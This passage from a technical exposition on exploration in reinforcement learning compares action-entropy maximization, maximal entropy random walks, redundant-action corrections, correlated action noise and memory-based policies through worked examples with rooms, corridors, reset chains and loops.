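When every link works in both directions, the long-run share of time in state i is ψ_i², scaled so that the shares sum to one. The square has a simple explanation. In a very long run with all paths equally likely, the chance of finding the agent in a state at some middle moment is proportional to the number of paths that lead into the state times the number that lead out. On a two-way graph both numbers are proportional to ψ_i. With one-way links they differ, and the share is the product of two different eigenvectors. (In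 *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni use a similar product in their EVE algorithm, which maximizes state-action entropy.)

The average action entropy of this policy is log λ, the maximum for any policy, because the number of T-step paths grows like λ^T and the entropy of a path cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of paths. The plain random walk, which takes each exit with equal probability, reaches only Σ k_i log k_i / Σ k_i on a two-way graph, where k_i is the number of exits from state i.

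As in the four-room corridor, choosing uniformly at every step falls short because the average also depends on how often the agent visits each state. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) gives the corresponding formula for a total, in which the entropy of the whole process equals the sum over states of the local entropy times the expected number of visits. A policy can therefore raise the total by choosing more randomly in each state or by spending more visits on states with more choices. Choosing uniformly makes each choice as random as possible, but it doesn't steer the agent toward the states with more choices.

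The second option requires knowledge of the whole environment, because the probability of a single step depends on the entire adjacency matrix (*Maximal-entropy random walks in complex networks with limited information*, 2010). Duda concludes that a walker could not use these probabilities directly, and treats them as an outside observer's best prediction of the walker's motion when little is known about it. A trained agent is better placed than Duda's walker because its critic learns V, which summarizes everything beyond each neighbouring state in one number.

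The agent's behavior can also be described without planning. According to *Large deviations of random walks on random graphs* (2018), the maximal entropy random walk coincides with the plain walk conditioned on reaching the highest possible entropy rate. One could simulate a vast number of plain walkers and keep only the rare runs that spent nearly all their time in states with many exits. These would look like the runs of an agent trained to maximize action entropy.

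The two walks can have the same entropy rate even when some states have more actions than others. Burda and colleagues show that this happens when the states fall into two groups, every link joins one group to the other, and all states within a group have the same number of exits. In a hub with four dead-end rooms, for example, the agent returns to the hub every second step whatever it does, so it cannot raise its entropy rate by steering toward states with more actions.

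An agent's preference for states with many actions also depends on how the bonus is defined. Some algorithms reward closeness to the uniform policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, instead of entropy itself. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to subtracting the logarithm of the number of available actions from the entropy. The uniform policy then earns the maximum bonus, zero, in every state, so the agent no longer prefers states with many actions. If the number of actions is the same in every state, the two bonuses differ only by a constant and are interchangeable, but otherwise they lead to different behaviour.

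### Five connected rooms and a corridor

A small example shows how much the pull can reduce coverage. Five rooms all have doors to one another. One of them, the junction, also opens onto a dead-end corridor of ten more rooms. Every door works in both directions, and the agent must go through a door at each step. There are 15 rooms and 20 doors in total.

The plain random walk spends time in each room in proportion to its number of doors. Four of the connected rooms have four doors each, the junction has five, nine corridor rooms have two each, and the last has one, for a total of 40. The corridor accounts for 19 of the 40, so the walk spends 47.5% of its time there. The average action entropy is (16 log₂ 4 + 5 log₂ 5 + 18 log₂ 2)/40 = 1.54 bits, and the state-visitation entropy is 3.78 bits.

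For the action-entropy maximizer, set ψ = 1 in the four ordinary connected rooms and ψ = b at the junction, and let each corridor room have r times the ψ of the room before it. (The last assumption is exact only for an endless corridor, but ten rooms are enough to make the error negligible.) The eigenvector equation then gives

- ordinary connected room: λ = 3 + b
- junction: λb = 4 + rb
- corridor room: λ = 1/r + r

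Substituting the corridor equation into the junction equation gives b = 4r. The first and last equations then combine to 3r² + 3r − 1 = 0, so r = 0.2638, b = 1.0551 and λ = 4.0551. The average action entropy is log₂ 4.0551 = 2.02 bits.

The squares of ψ are 1 for each of the four ordinary rooms and 1.113 for the junction, and they total 0.083 across the corridor. Dividing by their sum, 5.196, shows that the agent spends 19.2% of its time in each ordinary room, 21.4% at the junction and 1.6% in the corridor. The state-visitation entropy is 2.41 bits. From the junction, the agent enters the corridor 6.5% of the time, compared with 20% for the plain walk. Once inside, the agent turns back at each step with probability about 93.5%. On average, the plain walk is in the last room once every 40 steps, and the agent is there about once every two trillion steps.

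The optimal policy shifts from one walk to the other as the discount factor γ increases. At γ = 0, future choices have no value, so the agent takes every door with equal probability. For γ between 0 and 1, the soft Bellman equation has to be solved numerically for V(s), the value of room s, and the share of time the agent spends in that room is proportional to exp((1 + γ)V(s)).

| Discount factor | Average action entropy (bits) | State-visitation entropy (bits) | Time in the corridor |
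|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain random walk) | 1.54 | 3.78 | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 3.19 | 19.1% |
| 0.9 | 2.02 | 2.43 | 2.1% |
| Approaching 1 | 2.02 | 2.41 | 1.6% |

Each gain in action entropy comes with a loss of coverage, and most of the change has happened by γ = 0.9, which gives a much shorter horizon than most applications use. The corridor also adds very little action entropy. An agent that stayed in the five connected rooms and chose among their internal doors at random would have exactly 2 bits, so access to ten more rooms adds only 0.02 bits.

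The upper limit for state-visitation entropy is log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits. A policy can get arbitrarily close to this limit by going back and forth between pairs of neighbouring corridor rooms, rarely crossing from one pair to the next, and choosing evenly among the internal doors in the connected rooms. Its average action entropy is about 0.67 bits, less than half that of the plain walk.

The shortfall grows as the corridor gets longer. With 1,000 corridor rooms, the highest possible state-visitation entropy rises to 9.97 bits, but the policy that maximizes action entropy stays at 2.41 bits because it hardly ever gets past the first few rooms. There is therefore no upper bound on how much coverage such a policy can lose.

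The two walks also differ in their state-action entropy. The plain walk goes through all 20 doors equally often in both directions, so its state-action entropy is log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. This is the highest possible value, and the plain walk attains the maximum on every other two-way graph too. The maximizer reaches 2.02 + 2.41 = 4.43 bits. An agent with a state-action bonus would therefore choose the plain walk here, and only an agent rewarded for action entropy alone would avoid the corridor.

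### Small irregularities in large environments

The five connected rooms differ sharply from the corridor, but a much smaller irregularity can have a similar effect. In a ring of 1,000 rooms, an agent can step clockwise or anticlockwise, and one room has an extra button that does nothing. The eigenvector equation is now λ = 1/r + r away from the special room and λ = 1 + 2r in it, so r = 0.618 and λ = 2.236. The maximizer spends 44.7% of its time in the special room because pressing the useless button counts as a choice like any other. Its average action entropy is 1.16 bits, compared with 1.00 for the plain walk, and its state-visitation entropy is 2.40 bits, compared with 9.97. Burda and colleagues describe the same effect in their review of ladder-shaped graphs, where a single attractive site can keep the walker nearby.

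Removing actions can also concentrate the visits. Burda and colleagues studied a square grid with wrap-around edges from which they removed a small random fraction of the links, never more than one at any cell. Under the plain walk, a cell with a missing link gets three quarters as many visits as an intact one, so coverage stays almost even. On a 40-by-40 grid with very few missing links, the maximal entropy random walk only visited the cells around them less often. But with more missing links, its visits concentrated in one nearly circular region, the largest part of the grid with no missing links.

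They argue that this localization occurs for any fixed fraction of missing links, however small, once the grid is large enough. The radius of the intact region is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the grid's width, so the share of the grid that the walker uses shrinks toward zero as the grid grows. With a tenth of the links missing, their formula gives a radius of about 3 cells on a 40-by-40 grid and 6 on a grid a million cells wide. The formula is an approximation for large grids, so the figure for the 40-by-40 grid is only a rough guide.

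Whether an agent that maximizes only action entropy covers a whole maze depends on how the programmer models walls. If a wall removes a move from the list of available actions, the agent seeks out the largest open space and ignores most of the maze. If the move stays on the list but fails, the uniform policy is optimal and visits all cells equally often in the long run, even though the floor plan and the reachable cells are the same.

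Localization does not always occur. In *Maximal Entropy Random Walks in ℤ*, Duboux, Gerin and Offret (2025) study an infinite line of states where some randomly placed states have extra actions that leave the walker in place. A longer run of favourable states always lies further out, so no stretch of the line is the best. They prove that the walker does not settle anywhere and moves off in one direction at a constant average speed. A finite environment always has a best region, so this case matters less for trained agents. Discounting probably matters more, because an agent with an effective horizon of 100 steps has little to gain from a better region thousands of steps away.

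### How long the walk takes to settle

The long-run shares describe an agent only after it has had time to reach them. Burda and colleagues expect a walker on a damaged grid to find a fairly large intact region, stay there for some time and then move on to a larger one. Nothing blocks the walker from leaving a region, but to reach the next one it has to cross cells with fewer available moves, and its policy makes such crossings rare.

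*Maximal Entropy Random Walk* (Ochab, 2012) measures the delay on ladder graphs, which are two parallel chains of nodes joined by rungs and closed into a ring. Ochab removed the same number of rungs at two places, leaving two intact stretches of equal length. In the long run, the walker spends equal time in each stretch. He started the walker in the middle of one stretch and computed how quickly the probability of finding it in that stretch fell toward one half, for ladders of 48 to 512 nodes and gaps of 1 to 10 missing rungs.

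For the plain walk, the relaxation time grew with the square of the ladder's size, as in ordinary diffusion, and the gaps made no difference. For the maximal entropy random walk, it grew exponentially with the size of the gaps. In the limit of long ladders, his fit implies that each additional missing rung multiplies the time by about 2.6, so ten missing rungs slow the walker by a factor of more than 10,000. The walker doesn't need the rungs to cross a gap, since the two chains run through it unbroken. Over a run of realistic length, such an agent would probably cover only the stretch where it started, and its visits would be less even than the long-run distribution suggests.

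Ochab also found the opposite on Cayley trees, where the maximal entropy random walk settles much faster than the plain one. In a Cayley tree, every node branches into the same number of new nodes, except the root, which can have a different number of branches, and the outermost nodes, which have none. For a tree with three branches at the root, two at every later node and 20 generations, Ochab's formulas give relaxation times of a few hundred steps for the maximal entropy walk and millions for the plain walk. The plain walk is slow because it wanders for a long time among the outer branches, which the maximal entropy walk mostly avoids. The outermost generation contains half of all the nodes, and the plain walk spends a quarter of its time there, compared with about 0.15% for the maximal entropy walk.

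## Random actions that reach few states

When every state has the same number of actions, the uniform policy maximizes action entropy, as the previous section showed. How well it covers the environment depends on where the actions lead. One wrong move may send the agent back to the start, or several actions may have the same effect, and either can keep the visits uneven however long the agent runs. Successive steps may also cancel out, but this only delays an even spread.

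### A chain with resets

One example is a chain of ten states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent to the next state, and the other returns it to the start. In the last state, both actions return it to the start. The uniform policy has the maximum action entropy, one bit, in every state.

The only way into any state other than the start is to advance from the state before it, which the agent does on half of its visits there. The long-run visits therefore halve with each state. The shares are proportional to 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1, which add up to 1,023. The start gets just over half of the visits and the last state about a tenth of a percent. With k running from 0 to 9, the state-visitation entropy is

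H(S) = log₂ 1023 − (Σ k·2ᵏ)/1023 = 9.999 − 8.010 = 1.99 bits.

An agent that always advances cycles through all ten states. Its action entropy is zero and its state-visitation entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

To reach the last state from the start, the agent needs nine advances in a row. Let E_m be the average number of steps until it has made m advances in a row. From there it takes one more step, which succeeds half the time and otherwise sends it back to begin again, so

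E_{m+1} = E_m + 1 + ½E_{m+1}, or E_{m+1} = 2E_m + 2.

Starting from E₀ = 0, the recurrence gives E₁ = 2, E₂ = 6, E₃ = 14 and, in general, E_m = 2^{m+1} − 2. For nine advances, the average is 1,022 steps, compared with 9 for the agent that always advances. The table also includes two policies between these extremes.

| Probability of advancing | Action entropy (bits) | State-visitation entropy (bits) | Average steps to the last state |
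|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1,022 |
| 3/4 | 0.81 | 2.91 | 49 |
| 9/10 | 0.47 | 3.26 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 3.32 | 9 |

As the chain gets longer, the uniform policy's state-visitation entropy never rises above 2 bits, while the maximum possible value grows with the logarithm of the number of states. With 30 states, the uniform policy takes more than a billion steps on average to reach the last one. If the only reward were there, an agent that began with random actions would in practice never find it.

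The reset limits exploration much more than the number of states does. Suppose the second action instead moves the agent back one state, and a move past either end leaves it in place. The uniform policy then visits all ten states equally often in the long run, and it reaches the last state in 90 steps on average instead of 1,022. With 30 states, it takes 870 steps on average.

### Cover times

Mathematicians study the same contrast through the cover time of a graph, which is the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every node from the worst starting node. *Stationary distribution and cover time of random walks on random digraphs* (Cooper and Frieze, 2011) summarizes the known bounds. If every link works in both directions, the cover time of a graph with n nodes and m links is at most 2m(n − 1). For large n, it lies between about n ln n and (4/27)n³. In the slowest graphs,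 two thirds of the nodes are all linked to one another and the remaining third form a path leading away from them, much like the connected rooms and corridor of the previous section. With 30 nodes, (4/27)n³ is only 4,000 steps.

If every node also has the same number of links, the upper bound falls to the order of n², according to *The Cover Time of Deterministic Random Walks* (2010).

One-way links remove these guarantees. Cooper and Frieze give the example of a one-way loop in which every node except the first and last also links back to the first. The average time to get from the first node to the last grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ. The loop is the same as the reset chain except that the agent cannot fail at the start, which reduces the average for ten states from 1,022 steps to 766.

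But one-way links don't always cause long cover times. *Random Walk on Directed Dynamic Graphs* (2011) identifies balanced graphs, in which every node has as many links in as out, as a class where the cover time grows only as a power of n. The reset chain is far from balanced, since 11 of its 20 state-action pairs lead to the start and only one leads to each of the other states.

One-way links placed at random also don't cause exponential cover times. Cooper and Frieze study graphs in which each possible one-way link exists with the same probability. If there are enough links to connect the graph, the cover time is almost always close to a constant times n ln n. For 10,000 nodes with about 18 exits each, their formula gives roughly 128,000 steps. Exponential times require links that repeatedly undo the agent's progress, such as when a robot falls over or a game restarts after a mistake.

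### Redundant actions

A uniform policy can also reach some states more often than others because several actions have the same effect. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) gives the example of a state with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. The uniform policy has the highest action entropy, 1.585 bits, but it reaches the two next states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so its next-state entropy is 0.918 bits. To reach the maximum next-state entropy of 1 bit, a policy must give the non-redundant action probability 1/2, but it can divide the other half between the redundant actions in any way. An even split gives 1.5 bits of action entropy, and never using one of the redundant actions gives 1 bit.

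Baram and colleagues propose to reward next-state entropy instead of action entropy. For deterministic environments they define the redundancy score of an action as the total probability that the policy gives to other actions with the same next state:

η(s, a) = Σ π(a′|s), summed over all a′ ≠ a that lead from s to the same state as a.

The usual bonus for an action is −log π(a|s), whose average is the action entropy. The corrected bonus is

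−log( π(a|s) + η(s, a) ).

Under the uniform policy in the three-action example, the usual bonus is 1.585 bits for every action. The corrected bonus treats all actions that do the same thing as one action, so it is 0.585 bits for each redundant action and 1.585 bits for the lone one. Training therefore shifts probability toward the lone action. The corrected bonus averages 0.918 bits, which is the next-state entropy.

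To compute the score, an agent has to know which actions have the same effect. Baram and colleagues train a model to predict the action from a pair of successive states, rather than predict the next state, which can be as complex as an image. If the model gives two actions a positive probability for the same transition, they are redundant in the state where that transition starts.

In noisy environments, they use the ratio q(a|s, s′)/π(a|s), where q is the model's estimate of the action's probability given the current state s and the next state s′. The average logarithm of this ratio is the mutual information between action and next state, which excludes the part of next-state entropy that comes from noise. They leave this part out deliberately because it is hard to estimate and because an agent that seeks out noise is harder to use for control.

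Their main experiment uses a grid of four rooms. The agent starts in the bottom right corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top left corner within 100 steps. It can move up, down or left, and has n identical actions that move it right. It receives no reward until it reaches the goal, so until then the entropy bonus alone shapes its behaviour. As n increased, SAC stayed near its start and failed to reach the goal, while their own version, MinRed SAC, reached it. With n = 35, MinRed SAC's action distribution was far from uniform.

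The agent fails at n = 35 because a uniform choice among the 38 actions moves it right 92% of the time and left only 2.6% of the time, or between two and three times in an episode. Away from walls, this uniform policy has 5.25 bits of action entropy but only 0.52 bits of next-state entropy. A policy that chooses the four directions equally often, and divides "right" evenly among its copies, has less action entropy (3.28 bits) but more next-state entropy (2 bits).

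Longer episodes wouldn't even out the visits. In a rectangular grid with the same actions, the agent moves between neighbouring columns equally often in each direction in the long run, so with n copies of "right", each column gets n times as many visits as the one to its left. With two copies, visits halve with each column to the left, as they do with each state of the reset chain. With 35 copies and ten columns, the agent's horizontal position has an entropy of 0.19 bits, compared with 3.32 for an even spread.

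Baram and colleagues then ran tests on games and simulated robots. For Atari games they used a different algorithm, MinRed Q-learning, which needs no entropy bonus. After each move, the algorithm also stores the same outcome for every action that the model classes as equivalent, so the agent learns about the whole group at once. To create redundancy, they replaced single actions with all two-action sequences. This enlarged the action set from 4 to 16 in Breakout and from 6 to 36 in Demon Attack, Air Raid and Name This Game. In Seaquest they kept the original 18 actions, which they expected to contain redundancy already. In various games, the standard algorithm, DQN, gained nothing from the longer sequences, while MinRed scored better, in some cases by a wide margin.

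The robot tests were five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with bodies such as an ant and a humanoid. Each task had a standard version, in which the agent earns reward at every step, and a sparse version, in which it earns nothing until it has covered a minimum distance, such as 15 units for the ant and 0.6 for the humanoid. MinRed SAC did significantly better than SAC on the sparse tasks and about the same on the standard ones. One would expect this if the correction helps exploration, because a reward at every step already guides the agent.

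Baram and colleagues report the Atari and MuJoCo results as learning curves of reward, averaged over five runs, with no table of scores. The curves show that the agents earned more reward, but only the four-room experiment includes a map of where they went. The evidence that correcting for redundancy improves coverage therefore comes mostly from an environment built to contain a lot of redundancy.

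Zhong, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *No Prior Mask*, repeated the four-room test with 1, 8, 16 and 32 copies of "right" and used DQN as the baseline. With more copies, DQN learned more slowly or failed altogether, and the DQN version of MinRed also got worse with many copies. Their method, which learns which actions have the same effect in each state and removes the duplicates before training the policy, continued to learn quickly. They also note that some environments already contain redundant actions. In the Minigrid environments, the action for picking up an object does nothing unless an object is in front of the agent, so in most positions it duplicates the action for staying still.

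Removing redundancy does not help with resets. Next-state entropy measures only one step ahead, and Baram and colleagues themselves call it a "myopic proxy" for state-visitation entropy. In the first nine states of the reset chain, the two actions lead to different states, so a next-state bonus still favours an almost even choice. The bonus also makes the agent slightly less likely to enter the last state, because both actions there lead to the start and the bonus is zero.

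### Steps that cancel out

On a large open grid with no resets and no redundant actions, an agent following the uniform policy still moves away from its start slowly. Each step has length 1 and a random direction. The squared distance from the start after T steps is the sum of the T squared step lengths plus a cross term for every pair of steps. A cross term is positive if the two steps point the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions. These cases are equally likely for independent steps, so the cross terms average zero. The mean squared distance is therefore T, and the agent is typically about √T cells from its start, or about 100 cells after 10,000 steps.

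A random walk also revisits many cells. Yuste, Klafter and Lindenberg (2007), in *Number of distinct sites visited by a subdiffusive random walker*, list the standard formulas for the average number of different cells it visits. On a square grid, the average is approximately πT/ln(8T) after T steps, or about 2,800 cells after 10,000 steps. An agent that sweeps the grid row by row visits 10,000 cells in the same number of steps.

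The number of different states a random walk reaches depends on the number of dimensions. On a line, 10,000 random steps reach only about 160 different states, because the agent often has to recross states it has already visited before it reaches a new one. In three dimensions, the number of different states is about two thirds of the number of steps.

A random walk rarely reaches many more cells than average by luck. Smith (2025), in *Full distribution of the number of distinct sites visited*, argues that in two or more dimensions, the probability that the share of steps reaching new cells exceeds the average by a given amount falls exponentially with the number of steps. He supports this with simulations designed to sample such rare walks.

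On a grid with wrap-around edges, the uniform policy has maximal state-visitation entropy in the long run, as an earlier section showed, but it takes a long time to reach every cell. *Percolation Perspective on Sites Not Visited by a Random Walk* (2021) gives the average time to visit all M cells of such a grid as about (1/π)M ln²M. For a 100-by-100 grid, this is about 270,000 steps, compared with 9,999 for a tour that never repeats a cell. A related formula in the same paper puts the share of unvisited cells at 71% after 10,000 steps and about 3% after 100,000, so the agent needs most of the 270,000 steps to reach the last few hundred cells.

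State-visitation entropy depends on whether visits are averaged over runs or measured separately for each run. If the agent starts in a random cell, every cell is equally likely at every step, so the averaged visits have the maximum entropy of 13.3 bits. But a single run of 10,000 steps reaches only about 2,900 cells, so the average single-run entropy is at most 11.5 bits. The uniform policy can therefore have high state-visitation entropy across many runs even if each run stays in one part of the grid.

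### Repeated actions and correlated noise

One remedy is to make successive steps tend to point the same way, which makes the cross terms positive and takes the agent further. If an agent picks a random direction and keeps it for k steps before picking again, its typical distance after T steps is √(kT). With k = 10, that is about 316 cells after 10,000 steps instead of 100.

At a randomly chosen step, all four directions are still equally likely, so the entropy of a single action remains 2 bits. But the agent makes a new 2-bit choice only once every k steps, so the entropy of the action sequence falls to 2/k bits per step. The agent reaches more states even though its action sequence is less random. Its behavior is non-Markovian, because each action depends on what it did before as well as on its present state.

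The same is true of continuous actions. Suppose an agent's position is the sum of its actions, and each action is Gaussian noise with a correlation of 0.9 to the previous one. Over long runs, the agent typically gets 4.4 times as far as it would with independent noise. Each action has the same distribution in both cases, but the correlation lowers the entropy of the sequence by 1.2 bits per step. To get as far with independent noise, the agent would need a standard deviation 4.4 times as large, which would add 2.1 bits of action entropy per step.

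Repeating actions also speeds up the reset chain. If the agent picks one of the two actions at random and repeats it for nine steps, it reaches the last state in 18 steps on average instead of 1,022. Repeating actions doesn't remove the bias caused by redundant actions, because an agent with 35 copies of "right" still picks one of them 92% of the time.

In ε-greedy exploration, the agent follows its current policy but takes a uniformly random action with probability ε. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, changed this method so that the agent repeats each random action for a random number of steps. In their open-grid example, the agent started at the top centre with a policy that moves straight down. Without this change, it hardly ever left a narrow band around that path for ε up to 0.5. Even with entirely random actions, it took very long to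 reach the bottom corners. The probability of ten random steps in the same direction is only about 1 in 262,000. With repeated actions, the agent spread over the grid much faster.

For continuous control, researchers usually add noise to the actions. The noise's colour indicates how strongly it is correlated over time. White noise is independent from step to step, red noise is strongly correlated, and pink noise lies between them. SAC samples its actions with white noise. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that white noise covers fewer states in environments that add up the agent's actions, because later actions undo earlier progress. *Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that pink noise significantly outperformed white noise and the strongly correlated Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise on a wide range of tasks, and recommended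 it as the default.

Wider coverage can help or harm learning, depending on the environment, according to earlier research cited in *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023). *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that drawing the number of action repeats from a fixed distribution was ineffective in complex tasks, especially those where a robot has to touch objects. Its method, which sets the number based on how new the state is, explored more broadly and earned more reward.

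López, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, compared noise with different amounts of correlation over time by simulating 1,000 paths of 10,000 steps in a square 2,000 units wide. All the noise colours had the same variance, so the differences in the results came only from the correlation. Paths driven by white noise stayed near the centre, and those driven by red noise often got stuck at the edges. Noise between white and pink spread the positions best. They note that white noise would be better in a smaller space and red noise in a larger one.

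López and colleagues also trained SAC and another algorithm, TD3, on 12 tasks with ten runs each. One type of noise became gradually more correlated during training, on a schedule based on infants' movements. It beat white noise in 56% of paired runs and was the only type to do so significantly more often than chance. Pink noise and two other moderately correlated types had better average scores than white noise with SAC but not with TD3. Red and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did worst. These results are much weaker support for correlated noise than the 2023 result, although López and colleagues kept training short and looked mainly at early learning.

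*FlashSAC* (2026), a version of SAC for robot control, sets the amount of randomness in its actions separately from how long that randomness persists. It sets the target action entropy by specifying a standard deviation, which is the same for every robot. The agent holds each noise sample for a random number of steps, usually few but occasionally many. FlashSAC repeats samples because ordinary correlated noise takes too much memory and computation when thousands of simulations run in parallel.

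A policy can also commit to a sequence of several actions at a time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025), a simulated robot arm that did this moved more consistently than one that chose each action separately. Early in training, its gripper paused less often and reached more varied positions. The evidence for the more varied positions is a set of plotted example trajectories, which do not measure the gain in coverage.

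An agent that reaches new states may not learn to return to them. *Latent Telepathy* (2026) describes a multi-robot task in which the trained policy ignored an alternative corridor. Adding sideways noise, correlated over about 30 steps, during only the first 40 of 600 steps raised coverage to 0.22, with a success rate of 0.51. With the same kind of noise throughout the episode, coverage was 0.12 and the success rate fell to 0.10.

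Even the brief noise had no lasting effect on the policy. Success through the alternative corridor stayed between 0.19 and 0.26 for the first 28 training iterations and fell to at most 0.06 by iteration 80, when the extra noise was still 3.6 times the policy's own. This was attributed to the other 560 steps of each episode, which outweighed the noisy ones in the training signal by a factor of at least 14. Larger independent noise has a similar drawback, because raising the standard deviation enough to reach a distant state weakens the signal from each action in the same proportion.

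## Deterministic policies that visit every state

On a four-by-four grid, an agent can follow a closed route through all 16 cells. It goes right along the top row, winds back and forth through the next two rows without entering the first column, goes left along the whole bottom row, and returns up the first column to the start. It always takes the same action in a given cell, so its policy is Markovian and its action entropy is zero. In the long run it spends a sixteenth of its time in each cell, so the state-visitation entropy is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, the maximum. Each run of 16 steps also has a single-run entropy of 4 bits.

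If transitions are deterministic, a deterministic Markovian policy can only reach the maximum of log n in this way. An agent that comes back to a state repeats the action it took there before, so from then on it goes round a single loop and passes each state of the loop once per round. To cover all states evenly, the loop has to contain all of them. (Random transitions can vary the route, so a deterministic policy may then cover states that lie on no single loop.)

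Some environments, such as a five-by-five grid, have no such loop. If the grid's cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move between cells changes the colour, so a closed route has an even number of cells and must miss at least one of the 25. The longest loop has 24 cells and a state-visitation entropy of 4.58 bits, while the uniform policy reaches 4.64 bits if moves into a wall leave the agent in place. This difference is small, but it can be much larger in an environment with a junction.

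### Two loops with a shared junction

Suppose an environment consists of a junction and two one-way loops that start and end there. Each loop has four other states, so there are nine states in total. The agent chooses only at the junction, where it can enter the left or right loop. Either loop brings it back to the junction after five steps.

An agent that always chooses the left loop visits five of the nine states equally often, so its state-visitation entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If it flips a fair coin at the junction, it spends a fifth of its time there and a tenth in each of the other eight states. This raises the entropy to 0.2 log₂ 5 + 0.8 log₂ 10, or 3.12 bits. No policy can achieve a higher state-visitation entropy in the long run, because the agent returns to the junction every five steps whatever it does. The coin flip adds one bit of action entropy every five steps, or 0.2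 bits per step on average.

An agent that remembers which loop it took last can alternate between loops. It visits the states in the same proportions as the coin-flipping agent, but its choices are deterministic, and it covers all nine states every ten steps. The table compares the policies over ten steps starting at the junction.

| Choice at the junction | Action entropy per step (bits) | Entropy of averaged visits (bits) | Average single-run entropy (bits) |
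|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same loop | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Coin flip | 0.2 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| Alternate loops | 0 | 3.12 | 3.12 |

The coin-flipping agent has a lower average single-run entropy than the alternating agent because it chooses the same loop twice in half of the runs. The difference shrinks in longer runs, to about 0.006 bits after 100 loops. The difference would never shrink if the agent could not return to the junction after its first choice, as in the three-state environment of Viteri and colleagues.

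The coin flip and alternation have the same state-action entropy, log₂ 10 or 3.32 bits, because both policies use the ten state-action pairs equally often. An observer who sees only the agent's current state is equally uncertain about the choice at the junction in both cases. Path entropy, however, grows by 0.2 bits per step with the coin flip and not at all with alternation.

To maximize long-run state-visitation entropy in this example, an agent without memory needs 0.2 bits of action entropy per step, while an agent with memory needs none.

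### How randomness replaces memory

The coin flip can match the alternating policy because of a general result. For any policy, however much of the past it uses, there is a randomized Markovian policy with the same discounted visitation distribution. Hazan and colleagues credit the result to Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of steps in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. The matching policy is

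π′(a|s) = d(s, a) / d(s).

In each state, it chooses every action as often as the original policy does on average.

To see why this works, consider how the agent can come to be in state s. Either it starts there, or it arrives from another state. With start distribution d₀, this gives the balance equation

d(s) = (1 − γ)d₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The equation holds for every policy, because the next state depends only on the current state and action and not on how the agent got there. By the definition of π′, d(s′, a′) equals d(s′)π′(a′|s′). With this substitution, the equation becomes the balance equation of π′, which has only one solution. So π′ has the same visitation distribution as the original policy.

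For example, suppose an agent alternates between the two loops, starting with the left, and γ = 0.9. Each choice comes five steps after the previous one, so it weighs 0.9⁵, or 0.59, times as much. The left loop therefore gets 1/(1 + 0.59), or 63%, of the discounted choices. A memoryless agent that goes left 63% of the time has the same discounted visitation distribution.

Mutti and colleagues show that the result also holds for the long-run and fixed-horizon distributions. In their matching policy, the probability of action a in state s at step t is d_t(s, a) / d_t(s), so the action probabilities can change with the step number. They count such a policy as Markovian because its action probabilities don't depend on the states the agent visited earlier.

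An agent therefore gains nothing from memory if the goal is the entropy of the averaged visits, but it can need randomness. If a run in the two-loop environment lasts only five steps, the agent chooses a loop only once. Choosing by coin flip spreads the averaged visits over all nine states and gives 3.12 bits, while every deterministic policy gives 2.32 bits, with or without memory. The coin flip varies the loop between runs but does not improve any single run, which still covers five states.

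### Why single runs favour memory

Mutti and colleagues argue that the usual objective rests on an unstated assumption of infinitely many runs. In their example, an agent starts midway between two rooms and has just enough steps to tour both and so visit every state. The Markovian policy that does best on average visits picks a room at random, tours it, returns to the middle and picks at random again. If both rooms are equally likely each time, the agent tours the same room twice in half of all runs. A person would remember the first room and go to the other.

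A deterministic policy that uses the history is always sufficient to maximize the expected single-run entropy. The proof treats the whole history as the state. The agent's only reward comes at the last step and equals the entropy of its state visits. This is an ordinary reward-maximization problem, and such problems always have a deterministic optimal policy. Here, that policy chooses each action based on the history.

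At any given step, a Markovian policy has the same action probabilities for all histories that end in the same state. If the best action depends on the history, the policy will sometimes take a worse one. Mutti and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at least the probability of a wrong action times the smallest loss a mistake can cause, and at most that probability times the largest. In a ten-step run through the two loops, the coin-flipping agent makes the wrong second choice half the time. Each mistake lowers the entropy by 0.8 bits, so the average loss is 0.4 bits, the difference between 3.12 and 2.72.

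If the two-loop agent had a clock, it could avoid this loss without remembering its visits, by going left at step 0 and right at step 5. A clock is enough whenever the start is fixed and transitions are deterministic, because the best history-based policy then always produces the same sequence of actions.

The two-loop example shows this if the agent instead starts in the first state of the left loop with probability 0.6 and in the first state of the right loop with probability 0.4. In both cases, it reaches the junction at step 4 and has time for one more loop. If it takes the loop it has not seen, it visits each of the nine states once, and the single-run entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If it repeats the same loop, the entropy is 2.28 bits.

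| Choice at the junction | Entropy of averaged visits (bits) | Average single-run entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.06 | 2.81 |
| Right with probability 0.6 | 3.17 | 2.74 |
| The loop not yet visited | 3.17 | 3.17 |

A clock does not help here, because the agent reaches the junction at the same time from either start. Of the two memoryless policies, the randomized one has higher entropy when visits are averaged across runs, but lower entropy within a single run. Its random choices balance the visits across runs, but also make the agent repeat a loop in 48% of runs instead of 40%.

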